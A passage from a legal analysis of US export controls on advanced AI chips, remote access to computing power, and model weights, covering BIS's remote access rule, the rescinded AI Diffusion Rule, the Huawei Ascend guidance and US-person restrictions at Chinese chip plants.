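In the preamble to the remote access rule, BIS claims that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments in which the Chinese company is the ultimate consignee or end user. According to Holland & Knight, BIS argues that the phrase "for an entity" also covers shipments made on such a company's behalf. Its two examples are a company that buys the chips directly or indirectly and one that is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". BIS adds that firms that read the control more narrowly and violated it should voluntarily disclose this.

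Two operators can therefore have sold identical services in 2024, yet only the one with the dominant tenant has a possible violation to disclose. If that operator discloses, it concedes an interpretation it might have defeated, but if it stays silent and the interpretation holds, it loses the usual reduction in penalty for disclosure.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review calls the position retroactive. BIS would answer that it has only explained existing rules and has made no new law for the past. National Law Review also somewhat overstates BIS's position when it describes renting to China as having always been a violation. Even on BIS's reading, an operator that rented 40% of its capacity to a Chinese company in 2025 acted legally, provided that the Chinese company had not bought the chips itself and other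 controls, such as the military ones, did not apply.

BIS has a reasonable argument that the wording covers rented chips, because in ordinary usage an operator can buy chips "for" a tenant and still keep them in its own data centre. The EAR have technical terms for the parties to a transaction, such as "purchaser", "intermediate consignee" and "end user", and BIS used all of them in the rule for Huawei. Its choice of the looser word "for" suggests that it wanted something wider. A data centre that serves only one Chinese company also defeats the purpose of the 2023 test as thoroughly as a foreign subsidiary would.

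The cloud opinions are also consistent with this reading. They establish that the operator exports nothing when it runs a customer's job, but the 2023 control concerns the supplier who ships the chips.

On the other side, the example BIS gave in the text of the control is a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider located abroad, so the Chinese company runs the data centre. If BIS had meant to cover a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants, that would have been the more useful example, because by 2023 it was the obvious way around the rule. The text also contains no percentage. A reader of "for an entity" in 2024 could have worked out that a building with a single Chinese tenant was risky, but not that 51% was unlawful and 49% was not.

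BIS's conduct after 2023 also counts against the claim that the 2023 control already covered chips used mainly by Chinese tenants. In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned only about military and weapons uses, which left out the larger part of the risk if the control applied to those chips. WilmerHale reports that BIS supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS (2026) describes the new rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the account of what BIS had always meant may not have come from the people who wrote the 2023 text.

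A more technical difficulty is that the headquarters test for the strongest chips was in section 742.6 for a time. If BIS accuses a supplier over an H100 sale in 2025, the supplier can reply that BIS has reinterpreted a clause of section 744.23 that did not govern the sale. BIS would have to show that the test meant the same thing in both sections.

The May 2026 guidance helps neither side much. In it, BIS told data-centre operators that they could keep using their chips, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that this assurance was for "bona fide" operators whose activities were "consistent with the EAR". An operator with a dominant Chinese tenant would have read the assurance as permission, but BIS can now say that it never covered that operator.

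BIS seems to have the better argument where an operator signed a contract with one Chinese company and then ordered the chips to fulfil it, because those chips were "for" that company in the ordinary sense of the word. Its case is much weaker where the chips were shipped for general use and a Chinese tenant's share later grew from 30% to 55%. Those chips were not for any particular customer when they were shipped, so BIS would have to treat the growth in the tenant's share as an in-country transfer. But its own cloud opinions had given the operator good reason to think that selling more computing time was not a transfer.

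### Using a model through an API

Most companies that use AI don't rent chips themselves. They send requests to a developer's application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and get back text or code. For example, a Shanghai bank might use a chatbot this way while the developer runs the model on rented chips in Osaka. The bank cannot choose what the chips do and never receives the model's weights.

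Under the older opinions the bank receives a service, and nobody exports anything to it. The AI Diffusion Rule was more specific. Its conditions for approved data centres are preserved on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations. Under them, API access to models and rental of capacity for inference (running a trained model) were "not prohibited" unless equivalent limits applied to computers in the United States. BIS removed the whole authorisation in November 2026, so operators can no longer rely on that provision, but its removal does not amount to a general ban.

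The new rule, by contrast, may cover chatbots. The preamble's list of indirect access, quoted by Holland & Knight, includes renting to a customer from elsewhere who is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) similarly reads the rule as requiring a licence when remote access is used to "train or supply models" for such companies. "Providing" a model could mean handing over a copy or letting the company use it. BIS uses the word in the second sense when it writes of data centres that provide computing power. BIS also says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them, and the recommender exception doesn't cover systems that generate content, so the rule doesn't exclude chatbots as a class.

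The 12 million threshold probably protects ordinary users, but how well depends on which chips BIS counts. If it counts only the chips that work on the bank's requests, the ten H100s the chatbot uses come to 158,320 TPP, or 1.3% of the threshold, and the developer would have to serve 75 more banks of that size before it needed a licence. If it counts every chip the developer rents, on the theory that the developer is a customer who provides models to a D:5 company, then serving one bank is enough to put a developer with 10,000 H100s in Osaka over the threshold.

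The first count fits the text better, because the threshold measures access provided "to or for" the restricted companies, and most of the developer's chips serve other customers. The second would require a licence for almost any large AI service that runs outside the United States and has a single Chinese corporate customer, a strange result for a rule about "significant" volumes of computing power. BIS has not expressly chosen between them, and comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027. A developer that wants certainty before then can serve its Chinese customers from a data centre in the United States, where section 744.24 does not apply.

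## Where are model weights made, and which law follows them?

A developer that serves a Shanghai bank through an API keeps its model's weights and can cut the bank off at any time. If it sends the bank a copy of the weights instead, the bank can run the model on its own machines indefinitely. BIS has written one detailed rule about such copies, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It never enforced the rule and removed it from the regulations in November 2026. Any later control on weights would also have to decide where a file is made when the chips, the engineers and the owner are in different countries.

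### Which weights the rule covered

BIS created ECCN 4E091 to classify model weights, and the E marks them as technology rather than software. According to BIS's press release on the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control initially applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ computational operations or more. A developer would need roughly 32,500 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days to reach that threshold, since each would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time.

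Published weights were exempt. The press release describes them as "widely available", but the EAR's definition of "published" also requires that the public be free to pass the material on. If a laboratory sends its weights to any university that promises not to share them, the weights are widely available but not published. A licence that lets anyone copy the file and forbids only certain uses comes closer to publication, since it does not limit who may have the file.

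Because of this exemption, an American company that needed a licence to send its most advanced weights to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur could post the same weights online for everybody, including people in Shanghai, without one. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, includes a clause stating that the guidelines for approved data centres did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". Few companies would have published weights just to avoid the licence, because companies usually keep their weights closed so they can sell access to them.

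Some closed weights were exempt too. In its press release, BIS said the control did not apply to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulation itself compared training operations instead of power, exempting a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks.

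If a developer would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best published model, the regulation exempted a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, even if clever engineering had made it better than the published one. A closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ needed a licence, even if poor training had made it worse. Under the press release's description, this second model would have been exempt. Developers could ask BIS to confirm that a model fell below the threshold.

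The threshold also rose whenever anyone published a stronger model, so a Chinese laboratory could free American weights from the control by releasing a better model of its own. Better training methods lowered the threshold again, though never below 10²⁶, because they reduce the operations needed to match a given model.

### When the computing cluster counts as the factory

Weights trained in the United States fall under US jurisdiction by the ordinary rules, if the EAR cover them at all. For weights trained abroad, BIS added paragraph (l) to section 734.9, a version of the foreign direct product rule. According to AGORA's copy, weights in 4E091 came under the EAR, whatever their destination, if a plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produced them and was itself an advanced chip or computer subject to the EAR.

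The computing cluster therefore counted as the plant, and the weights as its product. In the running example, the accelerator is subject to the EAR, so if the Shanghai company's subsidiary used enough of these accelerators in Malaysia to train a model above the threshold, the weights also came under US export law.

American jurisdiction extended from the design files and factory tools to the chip, and from the chip to the weights. This worked only because the same January 2025 rule made advanced chips subject to the EAR wherever they went. That provision remains in effect, so a chip in Osaka is subject to the EAR, but this no longer makes the models trained on it subject to the EAR as well.

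The term "major component" would have been hard to apply to mixed clusters. Suppose a developer in Singapore trained a model on 9,000 Chinese accelerators and 1,000 H100s. BIS could have argued, as it did against Seagate, that equipment used at any stage of production is essential if the product depends on it. The developer could have replied that the training would still have finished without the H100s, but later.

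A note to paragraph (l) extended the rule to weights modified after training, for example by fine-tuning or by quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. If a Shanghai company had trained a large model on chips with no American inputs and then quantized it, perhaps in an afternoon, on one H100 server in Singapore, the note's wording would have put the quantized copy under the EAR but not the original.

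### Who could receive a copy

Under the rule, companies needed a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country. BIS presumed denial if the end user had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the 18 partner economies. The Artificial Intelligence Authorization exception removed the licence requirement for many recipients, mainly based on where they were headquartered. The recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in the United States or a partner economy. The recipient also had to be outside Macau and Country Group D:5 and store the weights in a facility that met BIS's security guidelines.

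| Who receives an American company's closed weights | Result under the January 2025 text |
|---|---|
| Japanese company, at its data centre in Osaka | No licence if the facility is secure enough |
| Japanese company, at its data centre in Kuala Lumpur | No licence if the facility is secure enough |
| Malaysian company, at its data centre in Osaka | Licence, presumed denied |
| Polish university in Warsaw | Licence, presumed denied |
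| American company, at its office in Shanghai | Licence, without that presumption |

A company headquartered in a partner country could receive weights almost anywhere, but a company headquartered elsewhere didn't qualify just by having an address in a partner country. This makes more sense for weights than for chips, because files are easy to move and the company that has them is easier to hold responsible. But a Japanese company's server in Kuala Lumpur can still be hacked, so BIS relied on the security guidelines to address that risk.

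The guidelines included yearly outside audits against a US government standard for sensitive cloud systems, a ban on windows in server areas, and dedicated storage devices for the weights. They also limited how fast data could leave. If an interface's permitted output rate would let somebody extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API.

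A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which could be transferred in six months at a steady 127 kilobytes per second. A thousand users who each receive 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second exceed that rate, at about four bytes a token. Any popular chatbot would therefore have needed the narrow interface, which is how most developers sell access anyway.

The licence requirement also applied to deemed exports, such as giving the weights to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner economy. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at a laboratory in San Francisco could therefore work with the weights, but an Indian student on a summer internship there could not rely on the exemption.

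### Training for a foreign customer on American soil

A foreign company can train a model on chips rented inside the United States, so no chips are exported and the weights are the first thing to leave the country. BIS responded with Red Flag 28, a warning sign for cloud providers that help train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered outside the United States and the partner economies.

According to the US law firm Faegre Drinker, the red flag was meant for providers in the United States that train a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. Handing them over inside the United States is not an export to the subsidiary's parent, but BIS saw a substantial risk that the subsidiary would send the weights abroad. If the subsidiary did so without the necessary licence, the provider could be liable for aiding and abetting the violation.

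The provider was only expected to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A customer could answer no and change its mind a year later. The provider might have no way of knowing, since copying the file abroad leaves no trace in the provider's data centre.

The rule was stricter for approved data-centre operators. Without BIS's permission, they could not train a 4E091 model, "in whole or in part", outside the United States and the partner economies, or for a company headquartered outside them. BIS thus made the place of training a direct connecting factor, but as a condition of approval rather than a test of jurisdiction.

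### How much fine-tuning makes a new model?

Few companies use a model exactly as it was first trained. Under the rule, the threshold for fine-tuning was 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original training, whichever was higher. For example, a company might download a published model, train it further and keep the result private. Its version is unpublished, but a small amount of extra training hardly makes it a new model.

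Suppose the published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The threshold is then 10% of that, or 3 × 10²⁵, because this is higher than the fixed figure of 10²⁵. A company that adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations (about 6,500 H100s running for 90 days) stays below the threshold. A company that adds 5 × 10²⁵ exceeds it and can no longer rely on the original being public. The fixed figure is higher only if the original took less than 10²⁶ operations. For a model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁵, for example, 10% is 9.5 × 10²⁴, so the threshold is 10²⁵.

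Under a separate limit in AGORA's copy, approved data-centre operators could fine-tune a 4E091 model in places where they could not train one, if the fine-tuning used no more than 25% of the original training operations. For a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an approved operator in Malaysia could use up to 7.5 × 10²⁵, or about 24,000 H100s for 90 days. The text was unclear on whether repeated rounds counted together, so an operator could have argued that three rounds of 20% each were within the limit, although they would have totalled 60% of the original training.

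### What still applies to weights

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, records that the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025. BIS gave up enforcing it before the main compliance date, so no developer ever had to apply for a 4E091 licence under threat of a penalty. But the classification stayed in the text, and the law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

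BIS's plans for weights were also unclear. Its 2025 regulatory agenda included rescinding "portions" of the rule, which could have meant keeping the control on weights. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The November rule finally removed 4E091 and section 734.9(l).

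Removing the classification did not necessarily remove weights from the EAR, which cover commodities, software and technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item, and software as programs, which are sequences of instructions for a computer. Weights don't fit either definition neatly. They resemble part of the software, because they are numbers that a program multiplies by its inputs and the program is useless without them. But BIS's 2025 classification used the letter E, which denotes technology. A lawyer could also argue that weights are neither, in which case the EAR would not cover their export, but a developer that relied on this argument would risk BIS rejecting it, given that earlier classification.

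The cautious view is that closed weights made in the United States are subject to the EAR and fall into its residual class, EAR99. On that view, an American developer can send a frontier model's weights to a Malaysian hospital without a licence, and often to an unlisted company in Shanghai as well. It would still need a licence to send them to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to a company whose Entity List entry covers all items.

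The weapons controls also still apply, whatever the item's classification. A developer needs a licence if it knows that the recipient will use the weights for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for certain missile programmes. This rule is easy to apply when a developer sells a protein-design model to a known weapons laboratory, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. The same weights can answer questions from a bank's customers and help a chemist with a nerve agent, and the developer will rarely know about the chemist. Separate rules on what American citizens and companies may support can apply even if the weights are outside the EAR.

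A specialised model may also contain technology with its own classification. If a chip manufacturer fine-tunes a model on controlled process recipes and the model can reproduce them, sending the weights abroad may also release the recipes.

The question of whether weights are technology or software comes up again with foreign employees in the United States. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, which weights resemble because people can't read them. The distinction seldom matters while weights are classified as EAR99, because most releases of EAR99 technology need no licence. It would matter a great deal if BIS put weights back under a stricter classification.

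The rescission leaves a gap between the controls on chips and those on weights. If the weights are classified as EAR99, the Shanghai company's Munich subsidiary can train a model on 5,000 rented chips in Virginia and take the model to Munich or Shanghai without a licence, unless a listed company or a prohibited use is involved. The class of controlled weights that Red Flag 28 referred to no longer exists.

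The remote access rule may indirectly affect models trained abroad, since it can cover chips that a developer rents to train a model for a Shanghai bank. The case for covering the chips is weaker if the developer trained the model for the general market and sold the bank a copy a year later. In either case, the licence requirement would apply to the chips, not the weights.

### Could BIS restrict a single closed model?

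BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule lists no change that limits foreign access to a particular closed model. But BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence for specified exports, and WilmerHale reports that the new rule adds another such power. BIS does not have to publish these letters. Its 2022 letter to Nvidia about the A100 and H100 became public because Nvidia disclosed it to investors. The lack of a published order about a closed model would therefore not prove that BIS had never issued one.

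A letter barring a developer from sending its weights to certain countries would fit the EAR fairly well, provided the weights count as technology or software. A letter barring foreign customers from using the model through an API would be harder to justify, because BIS treats such use as a service in its cloud opinions.

### Three models, four rules

Suppose three companies each train a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and each model is well ahead of any published model. An American company trains the first in Texas. A Japanese company trains the second in Osaka on American-designed chips made by a Taiwanese foundry. A Chinese company trains the third in Shanghai on Chinese chips. Each company wants to send a copy to a Malaysian hospital in Kuala Lumpur that will run the model itself. The last two columns show two simpler rules that a group of countries could adopt, under which only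 one country's law would apply.

| Trained in | AI Diffusion Rule | US law since 19 November 2026 | Place of training only | Place of use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | US licence, presumed denied | Probably EAR99, no US licence | US law | Malaysian law |
| Osaka, on US-designed chips | US licence, presumed denied | Normally outside the EAR | Japanese law | Malaysian law |
| Shanghai, on Chinese chips | Depends on the foundry's tools | Normally outside the EAR | Chinese law | Malaysian law |

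Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Japanese company would have needed permission from Washington to sell its own model to a hospital in Malaysia, and it would have faced the same presumption of denial as the American company. Otherwise, American developers could have avoided the control by moving their training runs to Japan. BIS prevented this by basing the control on the chips used for training.

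If the Shanghai model's Chinese chips fall under 3A090 and their foundry used an essential American-derived tool, paragraph (l) covered the model's weights as well as the chips. BIS had little practical way to make the Chinese company apply for a licence, but it could have penalised an American company that helped distribute the model.

Under present law, the Osaka model could still come under the EAR in unusual cases. The foreign direct product rule for Entity List companies marked with footnote 4 covers "any item" made with the required inputs. If a cluster of H100s can count as a plant, as BIS assumed in paragraph (l), BIS might argue that a model trained on one in Osaka for a footnote 4 company is subject to the EAR. The Japanese company could reply that BIS needed a special paragraph to treat chips as a plant and has now deleted it. That reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because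 BIS also needed paragraph (l) to cover customers who were not on any list.

A rule based only on the place of training would be the easiest for developers to understand, and only Japan would regulate the Osaka model. But a developer can choose a data centre in a lenient country, and the rule would do nothing about a dangerous model once that country allowed its export.

A place-of-use rule would treat all three models alike, which suits the hospital's regulators. It would apply separately to each copy, so a copy of the Shanghai model in Texas would fall under US law. It fails when the harm happens in a different country from the use. If a group in one country uses a model to attack computers in another, the first country's law protects the victims only if its government is willing to enforce it.

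### Training runs in two countries

Developers can split a training run between data centres that regularly exchange updates to keep their copies of the weights identical. Suppose an American company did half of a 2 × 10²⁶-operation run in Texas and half in Johor, at constant speed over 90 days. Training reached 10²⁶ operations on day 45. Before then, the company could send the weights to Johor without a 4E091 licence. From that day, each routine exchange that gave the Johor site the current weights was an export of controlled technology.

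The American company could have used the headquarters exception if its Johor site was secure enough, but a Malaysian company running the Johor half could not have. If the American company had held approved data-centre status, the ban on training "in whole or in part" outside the partner economies would have stopped the Johor half unless BIS authorised it. That wording handles split training much better than a rule that depends on identifying a single place of production.

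A pure place-of-training rule would need a tie-breaker for models trained in more than one country. The rule could assign the model to the country with the largest share of the operations, but a developer could then change the result by moving 2% of the work. Customs authorities often assign goods to the last country where they were substantially transformed. For weights, that might mean the country of the final fine-tuning run, which can be short and cheap. The location of the engineers in charge is harder to fake than either, but using it would in effect be a headquarters test.

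### Merged and distilled models

Developers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their corresponding weights. For two models with a trillion parameters each, that takes a few trillion operations, which a laptop can do in minutes. A developer in Munich who merges an American closed model with a German one produces a new file without using an advanced chip. The laptop would not have met paragraph (l)'s definition of a plant.

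The American share could still matter under the de minimis rule, which also covers foreign technology mixed with US technology. Under 4E091, the American weights would have counted as controlled content whenever they needed a licence for the destination. As EAR99 items, they do not count in a shipment to Malaysia but could count in one to Iran. Whenever they do count, somebody has to put a price on the American half of a file in which every number comes from both models.

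Merging models also complicates the count of operations. Two closed models that each took 6 × 10²⁵ operations are below the threshold separately, but their total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it. Adding the figures makes sense if the merged model is better than either original. It makes less sense if a model is merged with a nearly identical copy of itself, because the result is almost no better.

Distillation is a bigger problem for this kind of control. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, on the answers. The student's weights contain no copy of the teacher's. Producing a trillion tokens at about 10¹² operations each takes the teacher about 10²⁴ operations. If training the student takes another 5 × 10²⁴, the total is still far below 10²⁶, even with the teacher's work counted.

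The January 2025 guidelines required approved data centres to secure their APIs against "model extraction attacks", a term that can include distillation, but did not require a licence for a student model's weights. In its November 2026 rule, BIS lists "algorithmic theft" among the threats from advanced models, but responds by limiting computing power. A Shanghai company could finish training that student in about 190 days by renting 757 H100s abroad, just below the threshold for remote access.

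## Can one country forbid the use of a chip designed and used in another?

A Shanghai company that cannot rent enough H100s abroad can turn to Chinese accelerators, above all Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei designs these chips in China, and a Chinese data centre can run them without involving any foreign company. On 13 May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and warned that using Ascend chips, even in China, risked breaking American law.

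### How use becomes a violation

Most licence requirements in the EAR apply when an item moves or changes hands. BIS based its warning on General Prohibition 10, which also covers use. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, part 736 of the EAR, nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, transport, service or use an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. No licence exception overrides this prohibition. It resembles the law on stolen goods, under which someone who took no part in a theft commits an offence by knowingly buying what was stolen.

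The prohibition therefore applies to an Ascend user only if the chip is subject to the EAR, someone has already violated the EAR in connection with it, and the user knows this. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers 3A090-level chips developed or produced by companies located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS considers such chips likely to be subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule, because the designer probably used American software or the fab probably used American-derived tools.

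For the violation, BIS points to three moments at which somebody probably needed a licence:

- The designer sends its layout files to the fab.
- The fab sends the finished chips back to the designer or on to a seller.
- A company marked with footnote 1 or 4 on the Entity List takes part in the transaction, as Huawei does whenever it orders its own chips.

None of these steps has to cross a border. If Huawei sends a file from Shenzhen to a fab in Shanghai, BIS treats that as an in-country transfer. A missing licence at any one step is enough to break the law, and anyone who later deals with the chip knowing of the violation breaks it too. On this reasoning, a company that trains a model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs in Hangzhou could breach US law even though the designer, the fab and the user are all Chinese.

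BIS issues the licences, so it can check whether Huawei had one. It knows much less about which tools a Chinese fab used on a particular wafer, so it says the chips are "likely" subject to the EAR. The case is stronger for at least some 910Bs, because TechInsights found a TSMC die inside one.

BIS wrote in the guidance that there was a "high probability" that the chips had needed a licence, a phrase that echoes the EAR's definition of knowledge. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, describes the guidance as notice to all persons and companies in the United States and abroad. After reading the guidance, a buyer would struggle to claim it was unaware that the chips might have needed a licence. But the guidance contains no evidence about any fab's equipment, so the buyer has learned only what BIS believes.

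The presumption also has a weaker legal basis than the one BIS imposed on foundries in January 2025, because it appears only in guidance, while the foundry presumption is part of the control list. If BIS brought a case against an Ascend user, it would still have to prove that the chip was subject to the EAR and that a violation had taken place. Crowell & Moring concludes that the guidance amounts to a prohibition on using these chips, but accepts that a company could in principle overcome the presumption. BIS advises anyone who wants to deal with such a chip to ask the supplier to confirm that BIS authorised the transfer of both the design file and the chip. Huawei's distributors are unlikely to have evidence of either authorisation.

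"Use" may also include remote use. A Munich firm needs no American licence to rent ten H100s in Osaka for ordinary commercial work. If it rents ten Ascend 910Cs in Shanghai, however, it is arguably using them, and General Prohibition 10 does not require the user to possess the item. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing would not help the firm much, because in them BIS decided whether the provider exports anything, not whether the customer uses the chip.

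BIS made one exception, promising not to pursue anyone who obtains such a chip solely to find out what it can do, for example by taking it apart. The exception refers to the capabilities of "an individual IC", so a laboratory that tests a whole server of Ascend chips and also trains a model on it cannot count on being covered.

### What BIS changed after the first announcement

The first press release went further than the guidance. The Japan Times reports that the Commerce Department originally said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. The department changed the statement within days. The later version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but mentions only "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. Export Compliance Daily's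 *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS kept the guidance in place.

The edit did not change anyone's legal duties, including those of a user in Hangzhou, because a press release cannot amend the EAR and General Prohibition 10 has no territorial limit. BIS still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" in the guidance, and still mentions imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges.

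The new wording is also closer to the law. The first version treated every use of an Ascend chip as a violation, even by someone who knew nothing of its history. General Prohibition 10 requires knowledge, and BIS has only presumed the earlier violation. The edit still mattered to companies' lawyers, because the first version suggested that BIS, the enforcing agency, was ready to bring cases. The new version leaves that open.

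China objected to both versions. The two governments had just met in Geneva, and the United States then cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% (Fortune, 2025). On 19 May, the Chinese commerce ministry acknowledged the rewording but said the guidance was still discriminatory (CGTN, 2025). Two days later, a ministry spokesperson said that anyone who implements the US restrictions, or helps to enforce them, risks violating Chinese law (Wang, 2025). Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* traces this threat to Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which forbids people to carry out discriminatory foreign measures.

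Suppose a German carmaker's Shanghai office needs accelerators. Buying Ascends creates a risk under US law, and rejecting them because of the BIS guidance creates one under Chinese law. Neither government forbids the office from rejecting them because its engineers prefer Nvidia's software, so the company's exposure in China may depend on the reason its legal department gave in an email. China has since gone beyond threats in another field. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 China's commerce ministry used its 2021 blocking rules for the first time, issuing a formal order against US sanctions on five oil refineries.

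### Americans at Chinese chip plants

A Chinese chip made without American inputs falls outside the EAR, so General Prohibition 10 would not cover it. Separate controls in section 744.6 apply to "U.S. persons" and cover their work even with items that are not subject to the EAR.

BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) define "US person" to include US citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees wherever they are, companies organised under US law together with their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese citizen with a green card is therefore a US person even while working in Wuhan. An American company's separately incorporated German subsidiary is not one unless it acts from the United States.

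These controls originally covered weapons programmes, and later military intelligence. They remain very broad for both, barring US persons from performing "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist either. In October 2022 BIS extended section 744.6 to advanced chip manufacturing in China. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren’t going to work the same* (2022) lists the thresholds as 16/14-nanometre logic chips, 128-layer flash memory and 18-nanometre working memory (DRAM).

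*Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) cites an estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals with US citizenship, including company founders. Companies reacted at once. The Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American employees to stop research work, and the Dutch company ASML told its staff in the United States to stop dealing with Chinese customers. The memory maker YMTC asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, according to *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions* (TelecomLead), which cites the Financial Times.

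BIS explained the rule in its FAQs on 28 October, sixteen days after this part of it took effect. The rule was narrower than many employers had assumed. A US person needed a licence to authorise or carry out a delivery to an advanced fab, or to service the equipment there. The table applies those answers to an American employee of a Chinese chipmaker, assuming the equipment is Chinese and not subject to the EAR.

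| Work | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Approving the delivery of an etching machine to the advanced fab | Yes |
| Repairing that machine | Yes |
| Preparing the invoice for it | No |
| Supervising a production shift without supplying or servicing equipment | Probably not |
| Repairing a machine in a separate building that makes only 28-nanometre logic chips | No, if the employee has checked |
| Packaging finished chips elsewhere | No |

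ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts* says this would have been useful to know on 7 October, when BIS released the rule, and doubts that the law required all the departures. The China Project had already called it inaccurate to claim that every American in the industry had to resign. But employers faced two weeks of uncertainty and a possible criminal penalty, so they had good reason to send people home, and the threat caused more departures than the rule required.

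BIS has since both widened and narrowed the rule. It used to cover only fabs in China, and now covers fabs in Macau or any Group D:5 country if their owners are headquartered in one of those places. But eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, the online text of section 744.6 as of August 2026, exempts people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a country in Group A:5 or A:6, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country holds a majority stake in their employer. An American engineer employed by a Dutch toolmaker can therefore service a machine in Shanghai without a licence under this control, although Dutch law may still forbid the work. If she repairs the same machine as a freelancer for a Malaysian firm, she needs a licence.

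Controls based on nationality cover people whom an origin rule would miss, but only while they keep that nationality. An engineer who gives up US citizenship and works in Wuhan for a Chinese fab is no longer a US person, and section 744.6 does not affect a fab that employs no Americans.

### Pressure without jurisdiction

A Malaysian operator that ran Ascend chips with no American inputs and employed no US persons would break no American rule, but BIS could still put it on the Entity List. A listing does not require a violation. The committee of US agencies that manages the list needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities run against US national security or foreign policy interests. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

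If the Malaysian operator has 2,000 H100s as well as its 200 Ascends, a listing could cut it off from new Nvidia servers, spare parts and American network equipment, so it will probably give up the Ascends to avoid being listed. The threat is weaker against an operator that has bought only Chinese hardware, because it has much less to lose.

A listing with a footnote also extends to foreign-made goods. Teter's 2026 law-journal comment *Out of Control* argues that the rule's text could stop a French company from selling a robot vacuum cleaner to a footnote-listed Chinese firm because of how the chips inside it were made. By Teter's count, the firms with such footnotes include more than 150 Huawei affiliates and nearly 100 companies with alleged links to Chinese AI.

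Crowell & Moring compares the threat of listing to a "secondary sanction". That term usually describes a penalty such as cutting off a Turkish bank's access to dollars because it dealt with an Iranian company, even if the deal had no American element. The Malaysian operator is in a similar position, since Washington uses something it controls to change conduct it does not regulate. But a listing is milder than most such sanctions because it does not freeze assets or stop a Thai customer from renting the operator's servers. BIS can also argue that every country may choose who receives its own exports, though that argument is weaker for goods made in other countries, such as French vacuum cleaners.

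BIS has used the Entity List heavily, and it listed Sophgo without first proving a violation in court. BIS says in the summary of the November 2026 remote access rule that it will consider listings and temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons involved in evading the rule.

BIS also enforced the EAR against Seagate, but the penalty was for selling hard drives to Huawei, not for using them. On the same facts, General Prohibition 10 could arguably apply to users too, since anyone who has read about the settlement and still runs one of the drives may be using an item sold in breach of the EAR. BIS would gain little by pursuing these users, but the prohibition lets it decide whether to do so.

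The Ascend guidance is a warning of this kind. BIS did not accuse any user in it, and a Chinese company that is on the Entity List, has no American assets and buys nothing from American suppliers can ignore it with little risk. A London bank that finances a data centre full of Ascends can't ignore it if the bank has a New York branch, because the prohibition covers financing.

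## How do other governments draw the line?

A Malaysian operator with Ascend chips in its data centre has to consider American law, even though the chips, the building and the staff are all outside the United States. Few other governments expect this of foreigners. The European Union, Japan, Taiwan and Malaysia mostly control what leaves their own territory. China did much the same until 2024, when it followed the American model and gave itself the power to control foreign-made goods.

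### The European Union's customs border

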